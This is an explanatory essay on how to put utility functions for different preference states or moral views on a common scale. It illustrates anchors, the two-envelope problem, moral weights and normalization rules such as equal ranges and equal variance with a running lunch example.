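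Even a complete ranking across cells may not be enough to fix their relative scales. Scholz and Troccoli Moretti need a "richness" condition so that no block of cells can be scaled independently of the rest. If we put lotteries between sore lunches in one cell and lotteries between well lunches in another, the woman's preferences fail this condition. Her sore lunches have utilities from −4 to −1 and her well lunches from 0 to 1, so she never finds a sore lunch exactly as good as a well one. We can therefore stretch either range without changing her ranking. To fix the scale, we need her ranking of lotteries that mix the two states, or an outcome, such as the ticket, that she can judge in both.

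*Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) finds a similar limit when the separate functions describe different attributes of one option. Most questions in its method are local, covering a few attributes at a time, and each group of attributes has a top and a bottom anchor. The answers show where each level lies between its own group's anchors. But to learn how much one group matters compared with another, a program has to ask about complete outcomes.

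### Money as the common unit

Money looks like an ideal anchor because people can exchange it for almost anything. If the woman would pay up to $2 to have a bagel instead of soup when she is well, and up to $6 to have soup instead of a bagel when she is sore, her scale is 6/2 = 3. Finding it requires no lotteries, and the sums are small enough that each dollar she pays is worth about the same to her as the last.

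The calculation works only if a dollar is worth the same to her in both states. Suppose the soreness came from a long illness that also stopped her from travelling and going out, so that a dollar was worth half as much to her as when healthy. The $6 she would pay when sore is then worth $3 in healthy-state dollars, and her scale is 1.5.

| At a 0.3 chance of soreness | Advantage of soup when sore | Advantage of bagel when well | Better order |
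|---|---|---|---|
| Counting every dollar equally | 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 | 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 | soup |
| Counting a dollar as half when sore | 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 | 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 | bagel |

The amount she would pay for the right lunch measures the value of that lunch divided by the value of a dollar. A high price may mean that lunch matters a great deal or that money matters very little. To correct for this, she has to compare the value of a dollar across the two preference states, which is the kind of comparison she was trying to avoid.

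If her mouth would be sore only today, she can choose a better kind of payment: money due next month, when she will be well in either case. Next month's dollars are then as good an anchor as the concert ticket. Neither works for a long illness, when she might also be unable to go to the concert.

In the LessWrong essay *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, Stuart Armstrong proposes a different kind of payment. A player in a game with two possible outcomes can give up some of her own utility to switch from one to the other, and the most she would give up becomes the unit for her utility function. In one version, she gives up utility to take control of a decision from a "nemesis" who wants her to have the worst result. In another, she gives it up to make a choice that would otherwise be made at random.

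The most utility she would give up is the difference in utility between the two outcomes of the game. At lunch, her nemesis would order soup when she was well and a bagel when she was sore. With the functions as first written, she would give up 1 to take over in either state, so her scale would be 1. This is the rule that gives every function the same range. If yoghurt were on the menu and the alternative were a random dish, she would give up about 0.57 when well and 0.4 when sore, which gives a scale of about 1.4. Both results come entirely from the numbers within each function, so she can't learn from either how much a painful bagel matters.

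One reader of the essay asked what it means to "pay utility". Another replied that the player accepts something bad outside the game in return for a better result inside it. On this reading, what the woman accepts in each state can be used to compare the two states. She might walk for five minutes in the rain to get a bagel when she is well, and fifteen minutes to get soup when she is sore. But this makes the walk the common unit, so the comparison depends on whether a minute in the rain is equally unpleasant when her mouth is sore.

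### Judging that anchors are equal, or just assuming it

Assigning 0 and 1 to the same two outcomes in every utility function does not by itself make those outcomes anchors. *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (2013) groups similar utility functions to help predict what a new patient wants. It describes the usual practice of setting the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0. It notes that the worst outcome need not have the same value for every person, but assumes that the functions in its database are already on a common scale. That assumption may be harmless for sorting patients by the shape of their preferences, but it would matter if a hospital added up the utilities to decide whom to treat first.

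One of Houlding's examples shows how much can depend on such an assumption. A person can receive an amount *r* between 0 and 100, and her utility is a rescaled version of log(*r* + θ), where θ may be 10, 20 or 30. A lower θ means she is more cautious about risk. Houlding assumes that, for every θ, receiving 0 has a utility of 0 and receiving 100 has a utility of 1. Receiving 50 then has a utility of about 0.75 if θ is 10 and 0.67 if θ is 30.

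But we could also assume that the first small sum she receives is worth the same for every θ. Going from 0 to 100 would then be worth about 1.8 times as much to her if θ were 30 as if it were 10. Both assumptions sound natural, and they can lead to different choices. The functions give no reason to prefer either one, so she would have to think about what the money would do for her in each case.

A judgement that two outcomes are anchors needs a reason of this kind. The woman has one for the concert, since a sore mouth today will not change how much she enjoys an evening next month. She can also test her judgement with a second pair of anchors. If the concert gives a scale of 3 and next month's dollars give 1.5, at least one pair is wrong or she has made a mistake in one of her comparisons. If both give 3, she has some support for that scale, though soreness could still affect both pairs in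 the same way, perhaps by making her care less about everything next month.

Anchors are harder to find between moral views, but some views agree on many questions. Suppose the person choosing between a burger and a salad is unsure only whether animals count morally, and both views treat promises between people the same way. She may judge that breaking a promise to a friend is equally bad on either view. If eating meat is fine, she finds giving up the burger as bad as a 1% chance of breaking the promise. If eating meat is wrong, she finds eating the burger as bad as a 9% chance. Her scale for the second view is then 9, and she should order the salad whenever the chance that eating meat is wrong is above 0.1.

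She treats the promise as an anchor because the second view adds animals to the first and changes nothing else. Breaking a promise is no less bad when moral concern extends to billions of animals, even though each human promise is then a smaller part of what matters. The anchor is much less secure if the second view also explains promises differently, for example by holding that they matter only because breaking them causes suffering. She would then have to ask how bad the broken promise is on each view, and she may have several plausible answers.

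## Uncertainty about the scales themselves

A person who is unsure of a scale can give each plausible value a probability, and then has to combine the values into a single number. *Utility Quilting* recommends the expected value of the scale, because the scale only multiplies a utility in the formula. But the result depends on which state's scale she sets at 1.

### Two averages that disagree

Suppose the woman has a 0.5 chance of being sore, and her scale for being sore is equally likely to be twice or half her scale for being well. If she sets the scale for being well at 1, the scale for being sore is either 2 or 0.5, averaging 1.25. Soup then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1.25 = 0.625 and the bagel has 0.5, so she orders soup. If she instead sets the scale for being sore at 1, the scale for being well is either 0.5 or 2, again averaging 1.25. The bagel then has an expected utility of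 0.625 and soup has 0.5, so she orders the bagel.

| | If soreness doubles the scale | If soreness halves the scale | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Well" scale set at 1 | well 1, sore 2 | well 1, sore 0.5 | well 1, sore 1.25 |
| "Sore" scale set at 1 | well 0.5, sore 1 | well 2, sore 1 | well 1.25, sore 1 |

When she knew the ratio between the scales, it did not matter which one she set at 1. Here it does matter, because moving from the first row to the second doubles the numbers under the hypothesis that favours the bagel and halves them under its rival. The hypothesis that favours the bagel then counts for four times as much relative to the other.

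To see what she is missing, let *p_i* be the probability of hypothesis *i*, and let *a_i* and *b_i* be the scales for being well and sore if it is true. Their ratio is *r_i* = *b_i*/*a_i*. The ratio of the average scales is

Σ p_i b_i / Σ p_i a_i = Σ p_i a_i r_i / Σ p_i a_i.

This is an average of the possible ratios, with each ratio weighted by *p_i a_i* instead of *p_i*. She therefore needs to know how much the right lunch matters on a good day under each hypothesis, in a unit that both hypotheses share. Without this, the result could be anything between 0.5 and 2.

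A LessWrong commenter called Karl made this point in 2013, using the same values of 2 and 1/2, in reply to a proposal to average the scales of moral theories. He also argued that averaging leads to a regress. Each hypothesis about the scales gives a complete combined utility function, and to average these functions she needs a second set of scales, one for each function. Those scales also depend on her preferences, so she is probably unsure of them too and needs a third set, and so on.

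The lunch example illustrates the second step if we take the two functions in the first row of the table and multiply the second by *t*. Soup wins by 0.625 to 0.5 if *t* is 1, the dishes tie if *t* is 2, and the bagel wins by 1.25 to 1 if *t* is 4. If she thinks 1 and 4 are equally likely and averages them, she gets 2.5 and orders the bagel. But she could equally leave the second function alone and divide the first by *t*. Its multiplier is then 1 or 1/4, and the average is 0.625, which is equivalent to a *t* of 1.6, so she orders soup. The regress stops only if she can settle a scale at some stage without averaging, for example by finding an anchor outcome that has the same value under both hypotheses.

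### Envelopes, elephants and chickens

The figure of 1.25 also appears in an older puzzle. Someone puts money in one envelope and twice as much in another. You pick one at random and may swap it for the other. If yours contains *x*, the other is equally likely to contain 2*x* or *x*/2, so swapping seems to raise your expected amount to 1.25*x*. But by the same reasoning, swapping back would then raise it again.

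Ackermans (2025), in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, traces one version of the mistake to a unit that varies. If the envelopes contain $50 and $100, you gain or lose $50 by swapping. But if *x* is the amount in the envelope you hold, the gain counts as a whole *x*, because *x* is $50, while the loss counts as only half an *x*, because *x* is then $100.

It is sometimes safe to measure payoffs in a unit whose size is uncertain. Ackermans proves that we can divide two payoffs by an uncertain quantity if we can split the possibilities into cases so that each divided payoff is constant within a case and the quantity has the same nonzero expected value in every case. The total in both envelopes qualifies if its expected value is finite, because that value is the same whichever envelope you hold. Each envelope's expected share of the total is one half, so there is no reason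 to swap.

Dividing the woman's scales by their sum also produces a tie. With the envelopes, we know that the expected total is the same in both cases because the money has a value in dollars. But the sum of her scales has no such independent measure, so she would be assuming that it is the same under both hypotheses.

Brian Tomasik's *Two Envelopes Problem for Brain Size and Moral Uncertainty*, published on Reducing Suffering, applies the puzzle to animals. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a chicken matters 2/3 as much as a human and a 50% chance that it matters 1/10 as much. On average, a chicken is worth about 0.38 of a human. Measured in chickens, a human is worth either 1.5 or 10, which averages 5.75 and makes a chicken worth about 0.17 of a human. Someone who could help either one human or four chickens would help the chickens on the first calculation, since 4 × 0.38 is more than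 1, and the human on the second, since 5.75 is more than 4.

Tomasik thinks we can solve the problem when the uncertainty is factual. Suppose we care only about how much certain neurons fire. We have measured this in humans, and we think two elephants together are equally likely to have half or twice as much of it as one human. Their expected value is then 1.25 humans. Because we already know the human amount, we have no reason to use elephants as the unit.

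The moral version has two utility functions. Two elephants matter half as much as one human on the first and twice as much on the second. If the functions are equally probable and a human is worth 1 on both, the elephants have the higher expected value, 1.25 to 1. But we can multiply the first function by 1,000 without changing the preferences it represents, and then the human has the higher expected value, 500.5 to 251. Tomasik concludes that any such average depends on an arbitrary choice. He would rather allocate resources through bargaining between the moral views. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) develops a new form of this idea.

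The same thing can happen within a single preference state. Tomasik quotes a 2013 example from a writer called AlexMennen, in which a person prefers B to A and C to B. She thinks the gap between A and C is equally likely to be twice or ten times the gap between A and B. She can choose B for certain or a lottery with a 20% chance of C and an 80% chance of A. If A is 0 and B is 1 under both hypotheses, C averages 6 and the lottery is worth 1.2, so she takes the lottery. If A is 0 and C is 1 under both, B averages 0.3 and the lottery is worth 0.2, so she takes B. Under Boutilier's condition, which gives the best and worst outcomes the same utilities in every function, she would take B. To justify that choice, she would need a reason to think the gap between A and C is the one that stays the same.

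### Treating one quantity as known

One reply to Tomasik is that our own experience already gives us a fixed unit for comparing humans and chickens. St. Jules (2024), in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, argues that we know how bad human pain is because we feel it. A headache gets no worse when we learn that the brain has 86 billion neurons rather than 100 billion. Theories of consciousness try to explain experiences that we already value, so when they disagree about chickens, we should hold the human value constant and let the chicken's vary. This supports the figure of 0.38. Measuring value in chicken units could also fail, because if chickens might not matter at all, a human's expected value in those units is infinite or undefined.

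*The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project* (Shiller, 2024) uses a similar argument to defend a project by the research group Rethink Priorities, which estimated farmed animals' capacity for welfare. The project assumes that pleasure and pain are what matter, so Shiller counts the uncertainty about how well brain size or behaviour indicates them as factual. Tomasik and Carl Shulman have suggested that the facts may leave open which states count as suffering, which would make part of the question moral. Shiller finds this more plausible for insects than for chickens.

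Shiller also points out that you can learn a ratio without learning which of the two quantities to revise. Suppose charity A is equally likely to be ten times or half as effective as charity B. If you would revise your estimate of B in either case, B's value is 0.1 or 2 times A's. The average is 1.05, so B is the better choice. If you would revise your estimate of A instead, A's value is 10 or 0.5 times B's. The average is then 5.25, so A is the better choice.

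The woman can likewise ask what she would conclude if she learned that her scale for being sore was twice her scale for being well. She might decide that a bagel hurts more than she had thought, or that a bagel on a good day matters less. If she eats lunch in good health every day but barely remembers her last sore mouth, she would probably revise her view of the sore days. In that case her well-day unit is fixed, *Utility Quilting*'s average of 1.25 is correct, and she should order soup.

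But a person who knew only the sore days well would hold the other unit fixed and order the bagel. In a comment on Shiller's essay, a reader called titotal imagines a human and an alien who can rescue only one of their two companions. Each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other species matters as much as their own, a 25% chance that it matters ten times as much and a 25% chance that it matters a tenth as much. If each holds the value of their own species fixed, the expected value of the other's companion is 3.025 times that of their own. Titotal takes this as proof of a mistake, since the situation is symmetrical. Shiller replies that it is only a little odd, because each has felt something the other has not and so has different evidence.

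Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, gives an example in which the symmetry leads to a sure loss. A person who has forgotten every experience has no reason to favour humans or aliens, so she would accept a penny to help humans. Once she has felt human pleasure and pain, she holds the human unit fixed and pays two pennies to help aliens instead. She could have predicted this switch in advance, because she would make it whatever the experiences turned out to be like.

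Shiller answers that her initial probabilities would have to be very strange. Suppose either human or alien experience is worth N, and the other is worth N/2. When she learns that human experience is worth N, she also learns that alien experience is worth N/2. For aliens to be equally likely to matter twice or half as much as humans whatever she felt, her probabilities would have to favour aliens from the start, or give every particular value a probability of zero.

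A comment on the LessWrong version of *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* gives a similar example with money. There are ten equally likely pairs of envelopes, from $1 and $2 up to $512 and $1,024. After looking inside your envelope, you should swap unless you find $1,024. If you swapped even then, the expected loss in that case would exactly cancel the expected gains in all the others. In the same way, how much a good-day lunch matters to the woman can be evidence about the ratio. If it matters far more than she would have expected any lunch to matter, the sore-day lunch is less likely to matter twice as much as that.

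In reply to the sure-loss argument, St. Jules says that nobody starts out without human experience, but admits that humans have more than one possible unit. An unpleasant feeling might matter twice as much as a frustrated preference, or half as much. If these are equally likely, each is worth 1.25 of the other in expectation. St. Jules suggests calculating separately in each unit and combining the results by a method that needs no common scale. A fixed unit therefore solves the problem only for quantities that the person can measure against the same experience.

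### The geometric mean

A reader of Karl's comment suggested using the geometric mean, which for two equally likely values is the square root of their product. The geometric mean of 2 and 0.5 is 1, so soup and the bagel tie. With Tomasik's numbers, the geometric mean makes a chicken worth 0.26 of a human and a human worth 3.87 chickens. These figures are reciprocals, so the choice of unit no longer matters.

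A consistent answer can still be wrong. When two ratios are equally likely, the geometric mean gives the same result as multiplying one scale by a factor and dividing the other by the same factor. In the lunch example, the scale for being sore would be √2 and the scale for being well 1/√2, or the reverse. The woman might revise her views that way, but she might also be sure of the scale for her good days and unsure only of the scale for her sore days.

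With unequal probabilities, the assumption is harder to defend. Suppose the ratio is either 4 or 1/4. If the two are equally likely, the geometric mean is 1, and an ordinary average agrees with it only if a good-day lunch matters 4 times as much under the second hypothesis as under the first. If the probability of the first hypothesis rises to 0.75, the geometric mean is 2, and the required multiple falls to about 3.4. Evidence about which hypothesis is true would then also change how much lunch matters under a given hypothesis.

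St. Jules calls the geometric mean "unprincipled" because it does not maximize an expected value, and notes that it fails when one of the values is zero. Even a one-in-a-million chance that chickens do not matter at all makes the geometric mean of their possible values zero. A commenter defended the geometric mean by citing forecasting questions on which it had combined several predictions more accurately than the ordinary mean. But we cannot score an estimate of a scale the way we score a forecast, by checking it against what happens.

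### A probability for each combined function

*Utility Quilting* also proposes assigning a probability to each pair of a preference state and a scale, with each pair having its own utility function. The essay treats these functions as parts of a single function, so averaging them is unambiguous.

The ambiguity returns when she has to choose the probabilities. Under the hypothesis that soreness halves the scale, a function with scales of 1 for being well and 0.5 for being sore represents the same preferences as one with scales of 4 and 2. She therefore cannot use what she would choose if the hypothesis were true to decide which function should get the probability. But when she averages with the other hypothesis, the first function leads her to order soup and the second leads her to order the bagel. Putting probabilities on combined functions gives a definite answer only if the functions already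 share a unit.

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, looks for that unit in the person's own desires. The person asks how much she desires an option, supposing a moral theory is true, rather than how much value the theory assigns to it. Makins notes that the problem of scale arises even between closely related theories, such as two that both give extra weight to the worst off and differ only in how much. At lunch, the woman can ask how strongly she wants a bagel on a good day, supposing first that soreness doubles the scale and then that soreness halves it. If she wants the bagel equally in both cases, she can use the well-day unit and order soup. Someone who cannot say how strong her desires would be still has the problem of scale.

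She could also ignore the separate hypotheses and ask herself what chance of soreness would make her indifferent between the dishes, given everything she is unsure about. An answer of 0.4 gives an overall scale of 1.5. If scales of 2 and 0.5 are equally likely, an average of 1.5 means that a good-day lunch matters twice as much to her if soreness doubles the scale as it does if soreness halves it. If she doesn't believe that, she should reconsider either her answer or the probabilities of the two hypotheses.

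## Rules that set the scales from each function's own numbers

The woman at lunch may be unable to say how strongly she would want a bagel in any state, or at what chance of soreness she would switch to soup. A normalization rule can still give her a scale. It measures the spread of the numbers in each conditional utility function, then rescales the functions so that they all have the same spread.

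This removes the arbitrary units. If we multiply the sore-mouth function by ten, its spread also grows tenfold, and the rule divides the ten out. But there are several ways to measure spread, and they give different scales.

### Measuring the spread

Bagel, yoghurt and soup are worth 1, 0.3 and 0 to her when she is well, and 0, 0.8 and 1 when her mouth is sore. The scale for the sore-mouth function is the spread of the well function divided by the spread of the sore-mouth function.

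| Measure of spread | Well | Sore | Scale for being sore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst (range) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best minus average | 0.57 | 0.40 | 1.42 |
| Average minus worst | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Standard deviation | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.97 |

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root, so equalizing one also equalizes the other. At a 0.45 chance of soreness, she orders the bagel if she equalizes the ranges or variances, but yoghurt if she equalizes the distance from average to best.

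Economists call equalizing ranges the "zero-one rule", and the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed a version of it for moral theories in 2000. To show that the rule was arbitrary, Amartya Sen pointed to an alternative that amounts to equalizing the distance from worst to average, and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli pointed to one that equalizes the distance from average to best. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, add three related rules, which equalize the variance, the average gap between two options, or the average distance from the median option. They also reject Hausman's claim that the zero-one rule is the only way to compare people's preference satisfaction, since all these rules are available.

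Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the rules with them, finds the distance from average to best the most appealing. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, he interprets the average as what an agent would get by acting at random and the best as what it would get by acting perfectly, so the distance is what the agent can gain by choosing well. His follow-up, *intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, adds that this is exactly how much utility an agent with no idea of its own utility function would give up to learn it. He sees less reason to count the worst result, and worries that doing so could expose an agent to extortion.

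### Which options to count

Lockhart measured the range over the options available in the decision. On a "narrow" account like this, the woman rescales her functions whenever the available options change, so she can choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. The following example restates one from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues using three preference states, with their probabilities in brackets.

| | Well (0.4) | Sore (0.3) | Queasy (0.3) |
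|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Toast | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Bagel | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If a menu has only two dishes, each function has a single gap, and all of the rules make these gaps equal in size. She then orders whichever dish she is more likely to prefer. Her choices form a circle, since toast beats soup by 0.7 to 0.3, the bagel beats toast by 0.7 to 0.3, and soup beats the bagel by 0.6 to 0.4. If she measured the ranges once over all three dishes and kept those scales, there would be no circle, because the bagel would average 1.1, toast 1.0 and soup 0.9.

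With two options, a narrow rule also ignores how much is at stake. Makins describes a lottery winner choosing between a malaria charity and their own family. The winner gives a probability of 0.4 to an impartial moral view, which values the charity at 1,000 and the family at 10, and 0.6 to a more family-centred view, which values them at 40 and 60. Averaging these values as they stand favours the charity by 424 to 40. A narrow rule favours the family by 0.6 to 0.4, and would still do so if the charity saved a thousand times as many lives.

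The numbers 1,000 and 60 may not be in the same unit, so we can conclude little from the first calculation. But Makins points out that sensitivity to stakes is one of the main attractions of averaging over moral views. It also causes "swamping", in which a very improbable view determines the choice because its numbers are huge. A narrow rule prevents swamping in the lottery winner's case by making the two views' stakes equal, whatever they were before.

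Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore prefer a "broad" account, which averages the range or variance over all the sets of options a person might face, weighted by how likely she is to face each. A decision about whether to lie can then have low stakes on a utilitarian view and high stakes on a Kantian one. They base the weights on the probabilities she would have before seeing any evidence, because otherwise her scales would change as she learned more.

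This makes the rules very hard to apply. To scale her two functions, the woman would need to know how today's lunch compares with every other choice she might have faced. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this because they want to say which choice is correct, and they treat how people should find it as a separate question. But the rules were meant to help someone who cannot make a comparison, and a broad rule requires her to survey a vast range of options instead.

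The spread can be measured over outcomes or over what the agent can do. Armstrong measures it over policies, because they are what an agent controls. A policy is a complete plan for responding to whatever the agent observes, such as ordering soup if her gums twinge and a bagel if they don't.

Suppose soup carries a one-in-a-million chance of an allergic reaction, worth −100 when she is well and −1,000 when she is sore. If the ranges are measured over outcomes, they are 101 and 1,001, and her scale for being sore falls to about 0.1. But she can only choose whether to order soup, not whether to have the reaction, and the chance of a reaction lowers soup's expected utility by about 0.001 at most. If the ranges are measured over what she can order, both stay very close to 1, and so does her scale.

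### The equal-say argument

Sen and Sepielli thought there was no good reason to choose one measure of spread over another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply with a principle of "equal say", under which two moral views should have equal influence over a person's decisions if she thinks they are equally probable.

They illustrate the need for it with someone who is unsure whether the total or the average well-being of a population matters. If she assumes that the two views agree about worlds with one person in them, the total view will decide almost every real choice, because in a world of billions the total can change enormously while the average barely moves. If she assumes that they agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view will decide almost everything. Either view can dominate even if she thinks it is improbable.

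Equalizing the distance from average to best does not always give views equal say. Suppose that on one view, three of four options are worth 1 and the fourth is worth 0, while on another view, those three are worth 0 and the fourth is worth 1. The views are mirror images, but the distance from average to best is 0.25 on the first and 0.75 on the second, so the rule gives the first view three times the scale of the second. Equalizing the distance from worst to average has the opposite bias.

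Their counterexample to equal ranges involves Sophie, who could save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. She is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism on which value runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confident in a view that absolutely forbids lying. On the absolutist view, every option is at the top or the bottom of the range. Equal ranges therefore make a lie as bad on that view as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the utilitarian one, which implies that Sophie should tell the truth.

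Equal variance helps because most options are close together on the utilitarian view. Suppose there are 1,000 options. On the absolutist view, half are worth 0 and half are worth 1, so the standard deviation is 0.5. On the utilitarian view, one is worth 0, one is worth 1 and the rest are worth about 0.5, so the standard deviation is about 0.022. Equal variance therefore gives the utilitarian view about 22 times as much weight as equal ranges would.

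That may still be far too little for Sophie. If saving her family of four takes up one five-billionth of the utilitarian range, she should lie only if the factor exceeds 50 million, which requires extreme options to be rarer than about one in two million billion. The example is a serious objection to equal ranges, but equal variance avoids the same result only if extreme options are that rare.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also give two formal arguments for equal variance. The first has four premises:

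1. If all options are equally good on a view, the view has no say in the decision.
2. A view's say is the distance between its utility function and the nearest "uniform" function, which gives every option the same value.
3. This distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between two points, with the value of each option as one coordinate.
4. Every option counts equally.

The nearest uniform function gives every option the average value ū. If there are *n* options with values u₁ to u_n, the distance is therefore

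√[(u₁ − ū)² + … + (u_n − ū)²].

This equals the standard deviation multiplied by √*n*. (The article leaves out the √*n*, which does not affect the result because *n* is the same for every view.) Views therefore have equal say when their standard deviations, and so their variances, are equal.

The third premise is the easiest to doubt. If we add up the differences along each coordinate instead, the same argument leads to equal average distances from the median. If we use only the largest difference, it leads to equal ranges. Straight-line distance treats all directions alike, which is a mathematical advantage, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that this does not settle which measure to use.

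Their second argument uses voting power, which is the chance that one person's vote decides an election. Suppose someone becomes very slightly more confident in a view. This can change her choice between two options only if they were nearly tied, and it can overturn a larger lead when the gap between the options on that view is wider. The chance of changing the choice is therefore proportional to the gap. Giving every view the same chance of changing a choice means scaling the views so that the average gap between two options is the same on each.

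But by the view's own standards, it also matters how much better the new choice is. That improvement is again the gap, so multiplying it by the chance of changing the choice gives the gap squared. The average squared gap between two options is twice the variance, so giving every view the same expected improvement means equalizing their variances.

The proof assumes that we know nothing in advance that favours one option over another. It also assumes that the chance of one option being available does not depend on which others are. The second assumption is often false for menus, since a restaurant that serves soup is more likely to serve porridge than a burger bar is.

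Even if both arguments succeed, they only show which rule gives views an equal say, and someone may doubt that views should have an equal say. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss the objection that we can be unfair to people but not to theories. They disagree among themselves about whether equal say matters to how moral views really compare. They think equal say is more clearly relevant if the aim is to stop improbable views from dominating, or to set a common scale for views that cannot be compared.

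The principle has little appeal in the sore-mouth case, because the pain of eating the wrong lunch is a good reason for the woman to give her sore-mouth preferences more influence.

### Adding dishes nobody needs

Now suppose the chance of soreness is 0.52 and the menu is a bagel, soup and rice. The bagel is worth 1 when she is well and 0 when she is sore, soup is the reverse, and rice is worth 0 in both states. Each function has the values 1, 0 and 0, so all the rules give both functions a scale of 1. She orders soup, which has an expected value of 0.52 against 0.48 for the bagel. She would switch to the bagel if her scale for being sore fell below about 0.92.

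The restaurant then adds porridge, which she finds exactly as good as soup in both states. Under equal variance, this makes her switch from soup to a bagel, though it should not. The well function's standard deviation falls from 0.47 to 0.43, while the sore-mouth function's rises from 0.47 to 0.50. Her scale becomes 0.87, and the bagel scores 0.48 against 0.45 for soup.

Suppose the restaurant had instead added a very hot curry, worth 0 when she is well and −9 when she is sore. She would never order it, but it widens the range of the sore-mouth function to 10. Under equal ranges, its scale therefore falls to 0.1, and the bagel beats soup by 0.48 to 0.052.

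| Rule | Bagel, soup and rice | Porridge added | Curry added instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ranges | scale 1, soup | scale 1, soup | scale 0.10, bagel |
| Equal variance | scale 1, soup | scale 0.87, bagel | scale 0.11, bagel |
| Equal distance from average to best | scale 1, soup | scale 1.5, soup | scale 0.25, bagel |

The curry example shows a more serious fault than the porridge example. If the curry is evidence of anything about being sore, it is evidence that food can then hurt badly, which would be a reason to give her sore-mouth preferences more weight, but all three rules give them less. A commenter on Armstrong's essay similarly objected that equal ranges can give overwhelming weight to a view on which nothing very bad can happen. The commenter would rather give a dollar the same value on every view, which is an anchor and not a normalization rule.

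Someone who favours equal variance could deal with the porridge by weighting the options so that soup and porridge share the weight that soup had alone. Her scale then returns to 1. Armstrong agrees that sensitivity to copies is less of a problem when the options have weights. But someone who uses weights has to decide what counts as a copy. She might count tomato soup and vegetable soup as one option or two, and that choice could change her order.

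Armstrong also tests the rules with irrelevant information, such as the colour of the ink in a document. Suppose the woman is equally likely to eat at a café or a diner, and she will know which before she orders. Her choice of dish matters only at the café when she is well and only at the diner when she is sore, by the same amount in both cases. If all policies count equally, every rule gives a scale of 1.

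Then the diner starts printing half its menus in blue ink and half in black. Her policies now include ordering soup from a blue menu and a bagel from a black one. Mixed policies like this have middling values on the sore-mouth function, so its variance over policies halves. Under equal variance, the function's scale therefore rises to about 1.41. The best, worst and average values stay the same, so the rules that use only those still give a scale of 1.

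Of the rules Armstrong compares, only equal ranges passes all his tests, since it ignores copies and irrelevant information and treats mirror-image functions alike. He calls it the "dumbest" rule and was surprised that it did so well. Another comment on his essay gives a practical reason to prefer variance. A program can estimate variance from a random sample of policies, but the best and worst policies, which set the range, may be so rare that the sample misses them.

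### The axiomatic case for equal ranges

The formal case for equal ranges comes from economists' work on combining different people's preferences. Harsanyi's theorem does not determine how much weight each person's utility function gets. "Relative utilitarianism" scales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and gives everyone the same weight.

In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) proved that this rule, relative utilitarianism, is the only one that satisfies their weaker versions of the conditions in Arrow's impossibility theorem. Under one of Arrow's conditions, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, society's ranking of the options on a menu must not depend on people's preferences about anything else. They mainly removed the part of this condition that stops society from responding to how strongly people prefer one option to another.

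Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler derivation. They start from Harsanyi's framework with the Pareto principle and add three axioms:

- Separability: how society trades off one person's preferences against another's depends only on those two people's preferences.
- Invariance: call an option redundant if everyone finds it exactly as good as some lottery over the others. If people change their minds about which lottery that is, the trade-offs between people stay the same.
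- Anonymity: society treats everyone's preferences alike, whoever holds them.

When each person's utilities run from 0 to 1, separability implies that a person's weight can depend only on her own preferences. If there are enough options, invariance implies that her weight can't depend on her preferences either. Anonymity then makes all the weights equal.

A change in how much the woman likes yoghurt illustrates invariance. Suppose that, when sore, she came to find yoghurt as good as a gamble with a 20% chance of soup and the bagel otherwise, where the chance of soup had been 80%. Her utilities for soup and the bagel would not change, but if she equalized the distance from average to best, her scale would fall from 1.42 to 0.94. If she equalized ranges, her scale would stay at 1, because yoghurt is neither the best nor the worst dish in either state.

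A similar idea in Peitler and Schlag's *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2024) explains what happened with the porridge and the curry. They call an option "comparable" if each person finds it as good as some mixture of the other options, though the mixture can differ from person to person. One of their axioms says that removing comparable options from a menu must not change the ranking of the rest. Porridge is comparable because it is exactly as good as soup in both states, so equal variance violates the axiom. The curry is not comparable, because when she is sore it is worse than any mixture of the other dishes, so the axiom allows it to affect her choice.

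They prove two theorems, which use different sets of options to measure the ranges. If people's preferences about options that are not on the menu must have no effect, we measure the ranges over the menu. If removing options from the menu must have no effect, we measure them over everything possible in the setting. In the second case, the curry affects her scale even when the restaurant doesn't serve it, so adding it to the menu doesn't change her scale. But she then has to decide which dishes are possible. If one of them were worth −99 when she was sore and 0 when she was well, her scale would be 0.01.

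Peitler and Schlag use an example from the economist David Pearce to show why options off the menu can matter. Four of five children would each get 1,001 toys under one plan and 1,000 under another, so they prefer the first plan. The fifth child will die under the first plan but live under the second. If we compare only the children's rankings of the two plans, the first wins by four to one. If we also consider outcomes in which each of the other children dies, one extra toy makes up a tiny part of each of those children's utility ranges, and the second plan wins. The example depends on death being similarly terrible for each child. The woman has no such reason to think that her worst lunch when sore is only as bad as her worst lunch when well.

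The proofs also require many options. Peitler and Schlag assume at least 2n + 4 options for n people, which would mean at least eight dishes for two preference states. Börgers and Choo assume at least three people and more than six times as many options as people. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl 2020) extends the equal-range rule to people with different beliefs by averaging their probabilities and adding their normalized utilities.

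Anonymity is the hardest of these assumptions to carry over to the lunch example. A society has a moral reason to treat its members alike, but the woman has no similar reason to give her two possible sets of preferences equal weight before accounting for their probabilities, since only one set will apply.

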